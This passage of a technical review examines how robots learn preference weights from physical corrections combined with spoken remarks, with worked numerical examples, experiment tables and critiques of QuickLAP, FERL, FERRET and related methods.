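The second case leads back to the single-weight rule when the mask selects one feature and the language model proposes no shift and has no confidence. The selected weight then changes by about αΔΦ and the others by almost nothing. One-at-a-time learning makes the same kind of update, but it selects the feature by the size of its change instead of by the person's words. The confidence has to be low because a proposed shift of zero with high confidence means that the weight is already right, and the robot will then ignore most of the push.

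### The word "lower" in numbers

Suppose a person pushes a cup down but tilts it even more, so that ΔΦ is 0.15 for closeness to the table and −0.20 for uprightness of the cup. They say "lower". The mask selects only the table feature, α is 0.5 and the leak is 0.01. The language model proposes a shift of 0.2 for the table feature and none for the cup feature, and s is 0.1 for both.

table: x = (0.1 × 0.15 + 0.2) / (0.1/0.505 + 1) = 0.215 / 1.198 ≈ 0.18

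cup: x = (0.1 × −0.20 + 0) / (0.1/0.005 + 1) = −0.02 / 21 ≈ −0.001

| Rule | Change in table weight | Change in cup weight |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | +0.075 | −0.10 |
| One-at-a-time | 0 | −0.10 |
| Mask only | +0.076 | −0.001 |
| QuickLAP | +0.18 | −0.001 |

One-at-a-time learning picks the wrong feature here because the tilt is the larger change. The mask alone corrects that choice. Adding the proposed shift makes the step more than twice as large, raising the table weight by 0.18, of which about 0.17 comes from the words. If the language model were less confident and s were 1, the table weight would rise by 0.12, and a little under half of that would come from the push. If s were 10, it would rise by 0.08, nearly all of it from the push.

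In their experiments, Abi Nader and colleagues used a leak of one millionth. They also limited each proposed shift to five times the size of the feature's change, which would be 0.75 for the table in this example. Words therefore cannot affect the weight of a feature that the push did not change. Someone who says "lower, and keep it upright" while pushing the cup straight down teaches the robot nothing about the angle.

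### The driving simulations

The first tests used a simulated car that drove too close to a traffic cone. More complicated scenes added a puddle and other cars. A simulated person corrected the steering up to four times per drive and made one of six remarks, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone."

The researchers measured *weight error*, the average squared difference between the learned and true weights after scaling both lists to length 1. It therefore depends on the proportions between the weights, not their overall size. *Masked pushes* is a baseline that uses the language model's mask but not its shift or confidence. The robot applies the all-at-once update only to the features in the mask.

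| Scene | Pushes alone | Masked pushes | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Cone, puddle and cars, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

QuickLAP had the lowest error of the three in every scene. The abstract claims a reduction of over 70% compared with both baselines, but this is true only of the scene with a cone and a puddle. Averaged over the four scenes, the reduction is 59% compared with pushes alone and 44% compared with masked pushes. The result for the cone and puddle is also uncertain, because the paper gives its standard error across the six remarks as 0.109, which is larger than the mean. This is impossible for a set of numbers that are never negative.

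### The arm simulation and the masked baseline

In the manipulation test, a simulated arm carried a red block to a target zone while avoiding a green block and another zone. The robot had seven features. The simulated person's remarks were vaguer than in the driving test and included "Go left", "Get away" and "AHH!"

| Method | Weight error | Approximate angle from the true weights |
|---|---|---|
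| Pushes alone | 0.1018 | 50° |
| Masked pushes | 0.1000 | 49° |
| Language alone | 0.0427 | 32° |
| QuickLAP | 0.0444 | 32° |

The angles are calculated from the errors by treating each list of weights as a direction in seven dimensions. For comparison, a robot that gave all seven features the same weight would have an error of about 0.122, or an angle of 55°. Neither pushes alone nor masked pushes did much better.

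Masking reduced the error by less than 2%, probably because a mask can only remove changes, including useful ones. The most important feature in this task was closeness to the target zone, with a true weight of 25, followed by distance from the green block, with 10. None of the six remarks mentions the target zone. If the language model correctly decides that "Avoid the obstacle" is about the green block, the robot learns nothing about the zone from that push. A robot that started with every weight at zero and learned only to avoid the green block would have an error of about 0.18, which is higher than the error from weighting every feature equally.

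The driving results fit this explanation. Masking reduced the error by 31% and 49% in the two scenes without other cars, where avoiding the cone had the largest true weight. It reduced the error by only 7% and 10% in the scenes with cars, where avoiding cars mattered more than avoiding the cone but the remarks were still about the cone.

The simulated corrections also contained little for the mask to remove. In the driving test, the researchers generated each correction by running the planner with the person's true weights, so the corrections contained side effects from feature coupling but no clumsy movements. The whole corrected path was better by the person's standards, as all-at-once learning assumes. A mask should be more useful with real people, who make accidental changes such as tilting a cup, but these simulations cannot show how much more.

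The proposed shift doesn't have the mask's main limitation, because it can make a step larger as well as block one. It can also use the language model's general knowledge of what matters in a task.

#### Language that already contains the push

Language alone did slightly better than the full method in the arm test, and about equally well in the four-lane driving scene (0.202 against 0.206). The name "language alone" is misleading, because the researchers removed the push from the update formula but still told the language model how the push had changed each feature. The driving prompt also describes the current weights as already updated from the push.

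The researchers also tried withholding this information. The model then could not work out what remarks such as "Careful!" referred to, and the weight error was much higher in both simulators. The push was therefore useful mainly as context for the words, and adding it again through the formula made little difference.

This also weakens the Bayesian reasoning, because the formula treats the push and the proposed shift as separate pieces of evidence, although the language model has seen the push before it proposes the shift. If the model mistakes an accidental tilt for an intended one, the tilt influences the robot twice, through the push and through the proposed shift.

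### The studies with people

Fifteen people aged 22 to 35, many with technical backgrounds, took part in the driving study. They used pushes alone, language alone and QuickLAP, each in a different scene. They watched the ideal driving, corrected the car with a steering wheel, a microphone or both, and then watched what it had learned.

QuickLAP had a significantly lower weight error than pushes alone (p = .040) and language alone (p = .015). Participants also ranked it above both. They rated it significantly more understandable than pushes alone, but its ratings for ease of use and predictability were not significantly higher. Abi Nader and colleagues also report that it was significantly more collaborative (p = .048), but their F value, F(2,28) = 2.71, corresponds to a p-value of about .084.

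Language alone did worse with these participants than in the simulations because they did not talk in terms of the robot's features. Some said things like "move to the right lane", for which the robot had no feature. One person said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, but the full method avoided learning the wrong preference. Another pronounced "cone" as "coin", but the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene had a cone and no coin.

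The study did not include masked pushes, so it does not show whether people need the proposed shift or only the mask. It also did not include one-at-a-time learning or the confidence method.

In the other user study, 12 people corrected a simulated Franka arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that the user pushes and twists, while explaining their corrections aloud. Participants in both studies used a controller instead of touching a robot, so neither study tested the imprecision that comes from pushing a real arm.

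### Vague remarks and wrong masks

In the driving simulation, QuickLAP was less accurate with vague remarks, but still more accurate than with pushes alone. Its average error was 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone." and 0.277 with "Be careful.", compared with about 0.51 for pushes alone. The error for masked pushes was identical for five of the six remarks and only slightly higher for "Be careful." This suggests that the language model could usually guess the relevant features from the scene and the push, and that clearer wording mostly improved the proposed shift. However, the features were probably easy to guess because the simulated driver was near a single cone. "Careful!" would be harder to interpret if the arm were holding a tilted cup over a laptop.

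A wrong mask does more damage. If the mask in the cup example wrongly excluded the table, the table weight would rise by only about 0.01, even with the same proposed shift. With the much smaller leak in the experiments, the weight would hardly change. The person would have to repeat the correction and hope for a better mask.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about how often language models make such mistakes. It studies learning from complete demonstrations, where a robot can also infer the wrong reason for a person's movement. The robot observes 19 numbers, such as the positions of its hand, a laptop and a person, and a language model uses the instruction to decide which are relevant.

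| Instruction | Share of selected numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that the model selected |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified | 71% | 88% |

The model mostly erred by selecting too much. In QuickLAP, this would let some unintended changes through, but leaving out a relevant feature would prevent the intended change altogether. A second language model clarified vague instructions such as "Stay close" by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. It found the right meaning 76% of the time. With the clarified instructions, the first model's masks were more precise but missed slightly more of the relevant numbers.

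Hwang and colleagues also compared two ways of using a mask. Deleting the unselected numbers worked well when the masks were correct, but badly when they came from the language model. Their own method keeps every number but penalizes the robot during training if its scores change when an unselected number changes. Demonstrations can outweigh this penalty if they show that the number matters, so a wrong mask does less harm. On a real arm, with masks from the language model, this method had 45% lower regret than a method that used the instructions without masks.

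QuickLAP's mask is closer to deletion because its leak is so small. A larger leak would let repeated pushes overcome a wrong mask, but the robot would also learn more from repeated accidental changes. With a leak of 0.2, for example, it would learn 0.2α times each accidental change when it relied on the push.

### Remarks about something the robot has no feature for

A mask can only select from features that already exist. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, a method that changes the list of features in response to verbal corrections. If someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add a feature for distance from the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronic devices, and remove an irrelevant feature for distance from a bowl. The language model also writes the code for the new features. The robot then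 learns the weights from demonstrations, not from pushes.

Removing a feature can also undo a mistaken spoken instruction. In one test sequence, the user first tells the robot, by mistake, to go near a bowl. A robot that can only add features keeps the bowl feature, which can go on affecting later tasks.

In 105 separate trials of each operation, the language model made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding features, 5.7% when broadening them and 3.8% when removing them. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit. In a user study, twelve people typed corrections for a simulated arm. They rated FLEX significantly higher for understanding what they meant than a method that only added features and one that only removed them. For avoiding unintended consequences, its advantage was significant over the add-only method (p = .047) but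 not the remove-only method (p = .074).

FLEX uses a remark only to decide which features matter, not how much they matter, so "Stay even further away from the laptop" changes nothing if the robot already has a feature for the laptop. QuickLAP could respond to that remark with a larger proposed shift, but it could not add a missing feature, so the two methods would complement each other. Both methods rely on a language model's common sense, which is a poor guide to unusual preferences, so a person who wants their cup slightly tilted may have to say so more than once.

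### Delay and silence

QuickLAP has to wait for the person to finish speaking and for the language model to answer two requests, one after the other because the second depends on the first. In the driving simulation, the simulated person's corrections were only about a second apart in driving time, so at real speed a slow answer would arrive after the next correction had begun. The language model had more time than that because the simulator took about a minute to run a drive lasting about seven seconds. In the driving study, the system recorded each correction for five seconds.

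Abi Nader and colleagues say the delay was acceptable at the pace of their studies, and they suggest running a smaller language model on the robot when speed matters. Even a short delay matters with a physical arm, because the arm's resistance would not change until the language model produced its output. The person might keep pushing because nothing seemed to have happened, and so be more likely to tilt the cup.

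When the person says nothing, QuickLAP goes back to all-at-once learning, so the original problem returns in full. A designer could use one-at-a-time learning or the confidence method for silent pushes, but the experiments did not include either combination.

The robot may often have no usable speech, because people don't always explain what their hands are doing and a factory may be too noisy for a microphone. Abi Nader and colleagues mention assistive robots as a possible use, but some people who need a robot arm cannot speak clearly enough for speech recognition. Typing would not help someone who already has a hand on the arm. A glance or gesture towards the laptop could identify the feature just as a word could, and Abi Nader and colleagues suggest adding gaze, gestures and facial expressions to the method.

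## Teaching a feature separately with traces and scene edits

In one-at-a-time learning, the robot guesses which feature a push was meant to correct. Other methods change what the person does so that the intended feature is easier to identify. The person either pauses the task to show the robot a single feature, or moves an object without changing the arm's motion. This reduces the robot's guesswork but takes more effort from the person.

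### Feature traces

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) introduced FERL, a method for teaching a robot a feature it lacks. If the confidence method described earlier shows that the robot's known features explain a push poorly, the robot stops and asks for *feature traces*.

A feature trace is a movement of the robot's arm from where the missing feature is strong to where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, a person holds the robot's hand over the laptop and leads it away until the distance seems right. They repeat this from several heights and in several directions.

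The robot learns from the traces how to calculate the new feature and adds it to its list with a weight of zero. It then returns to the push it could not explain and uses it to update its weights under the one-at-a-time rule. Bobu and colleagues say that the new feature is now the one that changed most, so the robot learns from the push how much that feature matters. The arm then returns to where it was before the lesson and continues with a new plan.

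FERL helps when the person cares about a feature that is missing from the robot's list. It would not solve the problem of the cup that tilts when someone pushes it down, because that robot already has features for height and tilt and would still have to guess which one the person meant to correct. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to robots that start with no features. The person teaches each feature separately, and the robot then learns the weights from complete demonstrations.

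### Learning from the order of the states

People are bad at putting exact numbers on a feature, so FERL relies on order instead. A neural network assigns a value φ(s) to each state s, meaning the positions of the arm and the objects at one moment. For any two states in a trace, the earlier one should have the higher value. The probability that state s ranks above state s′ is

P(s above s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

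Training adjusts the network to make the observed order more probable. Suppose the network gives 0.3 to an early state and 0.8 to a later one. The formula gives the correct order a probability of 38%, so training raises the first value and lowers the second. Swapping the two values would raise the probability to 62%.

In the 2022 experiments, traces had an average of 31 states. A trace of that length contains 465 such pairs, so ten contain 4,650. These provide much less information than 4,650 separate judgements would, because neighbouring states are almost identical.

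Training also pushes all the starting states towards one value and all the final states towards another, because with only the order within each trace, one trace could run from 1 to 0.6 and another from 0.5 to 0. If a trace has to begin or end partway between these values, the person can give a percentage.

The traces alone also do not determine how quickly the feature falls. A feature that declines steadily and one that stays high until the last few centimetres put the states in the same order. The difference matters when the robot adds up feature values to compare paths.

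Traces do not remove feature coupling either, so the person has to lead the arm away from the laptop in different directions, sometimes toward the table edge and sometimes away from it. Bobu and colleagues point out that ten copies of the same trace would be no better than one.

Even with varied traces, the network picked up accidental patterns. Its input was 36 numbers, 27 for the positions of joints and objects and 9 for the rotation of the hand. With all 36, it learned some features badly, so in the main experiments the researchers gave it only the positions or only the rotation. An automatic method chose correctly between the two about 85% of the time. The good results below depend partly on the researchers knowing which numbers were relevant.

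### Experiments with an expert teacher

An expert who knew how the algorithm worked taught six features to a seven-jointed JACO arm. The researchers compared the learned values with the true ones at 10,000 positions, many of them far from the traces. Four traces were enough to teach distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. The hardest feature penalised passing over either of two objects and, to a lesser extent, passing between them. With ten traces, the network learned the general shape of this feature but not the details.

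The researchers then tested whether a new feature improved the robot's objective. In each of three tasks, the robot had two features and lacked a third. They compared FERL with a neural network that had the same two features and learned from complete demonstrations.

FERL's objectives were closer to the true ones (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < .0001). The paths it planned between 100 pairs of start and goal positions were also better (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = .0001). By the rough measure used for the earlier studies, the choice of method accounts for about 36% of the remaining variation in the objectives' accuracy, but only about 2% of that in the paths' quality. In the Berkeley study of one-at-a-time learning, what the robot learned also improved more clearly than how it moved.

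When the robot started with no features, expert traces again produced more accurate objectives than demonstrations alone (F(1,535) = 148.8, p < .0001). The paths were not significantly better across all three tasks. The researchers then excluded the easiest task, which had one feature, and found a significant difference in the other two. They report F(1,397) = 5.75, p = .0097, but that F value corresponds to a p-value of about .017. This comparison is weak evidence because they chose it after seeing the overall result.

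### Beginners with a simulated arm

The user study took place online because of the pandemic. The 12 participants, who were aged 18 to 30 and all had technical backgrounds, used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. They watched an instruction video, practised on one feature with help from the researchers, and saw what the network had learned. They then gave ten traces for each of three features: distance from the table, closeness to a laptop and closeness to a person.

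The features the 12 participants taught were much more accurate than untrained networks (p < .0001). These features did not differ significantly from those experts taught in the same simulator (p = .096), but a study this small could miss a moderate difference, and Bobu and colleagues do not claim that the two sets were equally good.

Errors in the features mattered more when the robot had to combine several of them. When a beginner had taught one feature and the other two were already correct, FERL still learned a more accurate objective than the network trained on demonstrations (F(1,62) = 41.2, p < .0001), although an expert had given those demonstrations on the real arm. When beginners had taught all the features, FERL had no reliable advantage over the network. Bobu and colleagues suggest this was partly because it is hard to trace a path through three-dimensional space with a mouse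 on a flat screen.

No participant went through the whole process. An expert supplied the pushes and demonstrations from which the robot learned its weights, and the researchers told participants which features to teach. At home, a person who has just pushed the arm would have to work out which feature the robot was missing and think of movements that show it. This would be especially hard for a feature as vague as comfort.

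### Moving the objects instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues' method, FERRET, builds on FERL. The robot replays the same motion while the person changes the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. If the arm passes over a laptop, for example, the person slides the laptop out of the way. Because the motion stays the same, its length, speed and posture cannot be the reason for the edit.

| Property | Person drags the arm away from the laptop | Person moves the laptop away from the arm |
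|---|---|---|
| Distance from arm to laptop | Changes | Changes |
| Distance from arm to table edge | Changes | Stays the same |
| Length of the path | Changes | Stays the same |
| Posture of the arm | Changes | Stays the same |
| Distance from laptop to a cup on the table | Stays the same | Changes |

A person who wants the cup kept away from the laptop (the last row) can express this by moving one of the objects, but not by pushing an empty arm. However, the same relation is also a possible explanation for an edit that was only about the arm. Ngui and colleagues write that "the only explanation for the edit is the moved object", but knowing which object moved does not tell the robot which of its relations mattered. Moving the laptop may also bring it closer to the table edge or further from a person.

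The researchers collect both arm traces and scene edits in extended reality, which shows the person a virtual robot and virtual objects. The person can change an object's properties as well as its position, for example by replacing a full cup with an empty one.

#### The relational and graph models

FERRET has two kinds of model for learning a feature from these inputs. The *relational model* describes the scene as a list of pairs, each containing the robot's hand and one object. For each pair, it records the relative position and distance of the hand and object, the object's type, and properties such as whether the object is open, fragile or hot. The same small neural network scores every pair, and a formula combines the scores, giving the highest the most weight. Moving an object left changes its pair in the same way as moving the hand right, so the model can learn from both traces and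 scene edits.

The *graph model* computes the relations itself. It represents the hand and each object's centre and eight corners as points in a network, with connections that record their relative positions. Information passes along these connections before the model calculates the feature. Because objects are connected to one another, the model can represent an open cup standing beside a laptop, which the relational model cannot.

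Ngui and colleagues tested two versions. *Graph* passes information twice and keeps the full size of each distance, so large or distant objects can dominate. *SoftGraph* passes information once and limits the influence of distance, which keeps those objects from dominating but weakens the signal.

#### Three scenarios

| What the robot should avoid | Result with arm traces | Result with scene edits |
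|---|---|---|
| A laptop | All models learned the feature, but Graph needed more traces | The relational model learned it, the graph models marked too wide an area, and FERL found only small areas |
| A laptop with a harmless cup beside it | No model learned that only the laptop mattered | The relational model came close to the true feature, the graph models marked too wide an area, and FERL failed |
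| A laptop, but only when carrying an open cup | The graph models had almost no error for a closed cup, and FERL could not tell the cups apart | Not tested |

The scenario with the cup beside the laptop is the best evidence for scene edits. The relational model failed with arm traces and succeeded with edits, so the difference came from the input. When the arm moves away from the laptop, it also moves away from the cup, and either object could be the reason. Moving only the laptop avoids this ambiguity because the cup stays in the same position relative to the arm. Arm traces might also have worked if someone had moved the cup between traces, but that would have been a scene edit too.

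FERL's failure with scene edits is weaker evidence, because its inputs did not contain enough information about the scene. The relational model may also have succeeded partly because it can represent so few explanations. It cannot represent the distance between the laptop and the cup, so it could not learn that distance by mistake. The graph models can represent it, and Ngui and colleagues suggest that being able to mix information about different objects makes these models less robust.

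In the third scenario, the researchers gave arm traces with an open cup and the same number of "no preference" traces with a closed cup. This tested whether the models could use an object's properties, not whether scene edits help.

The evidence for FERRET is preliminary. Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and ran each test with five random seeds. They plan a user study to see whether people naturally correct the robot or the scene. They tested only how well the models learned features, and leave it to future work to recover the weights from edits that stop just where the motion becomes acceptable. Scene edits would also be harder to use in a home, where people move laptops for their own reasons and some objects, such as a stove, cannot be moved.

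### Questions about a single feature

A robot can also isolate a feature by asking about it. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) show people two situations and ask in which one the robot better respects a particular feature, such as distance from a stove. People can also answer that there is no difference, for instance because the stove is off in both. The robot learns from the answers how the situation changes the importance of a feature it already has. Since nobody touches the arm, the robot has no clumsy movement to misinterpret.

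In tests with simulated people, this method reached the same accuracy as the alternatives using a tenth as many questions about overall preferences. That comparison excludes the questions in the first stage of training, which numbered 100 per method when one feature depended on the situation. Twelve people also used the method in person and taught the robot their own preferences.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the robot itself predicts which features its first ten demonstrations left unclear, then asks for up to five more demonstrations that focus on them. This improved learning in simulation. But the researchers assumed that a person asked about an irrelevant feature will repeat their earlier behaviour, and a real person might invent a preference to be helpful.

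### Time and interruption

Bobu and colleagues do not report how long people took to give a trace, and Ngui and colleagues do not report how long an edit took. The only time reported for FERL is the ten-minute practice session, which was in addition to the instruction video and manual.

The survey gives an indirect measure. Bobu and colleagues had predicted that people would find teaching quick and easy. Participants found it easy to think of traces (p < .0001), but their answers on whether teaching was quick did not differ significantly from neutral before (p = .61) or after (p = .64) they saw the learned features, and neither did their answers on whether it was mentally demanding (p = .60 and p = .11). Some participants blamed the mouse, and one wrote that manual control "would have been a lot easier", but the study could not test whether the mouse was the cause.

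If each trace took 15 seconds, including the time to position the arm, a lesson of ten traces would take two and a half minutes. In Mehta and colleagues' study, people spent about 2.5 seconds per trial correcting a robot that learned one feature at a time, so the lesson would take about as long as the corrections in 60 trials. It could still be worthwhile for a feature that matters every day, especially since no number of pushes can teach a robot a feature it does not have. For a single task, it would be easier to hold the arm in the right place.

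The interruption can also be awkward. To teach the robot to keep a cup upright, the person starts each trace with the cup upside down, so someone whose robot is carrying coffee must first empty the cup or take it away. To teach it to avoid a laptop, the person must hold the arm over the laptop. Ngui and colleagues give this as a reason to use a virtual robot, which cannot damage anything. The person then needs equipment to see the virtual robot.

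False alarms would add to the person's work. FERL prompts the person for traces when its confidence falls below 0.1, a threshold that the researchers did not tune extensively. In the earlier calibration study, confidence was sometimes low even when the robot already had the right feature. In such a case, FERL would stop the task and prompt the person to teach a feature it already has.
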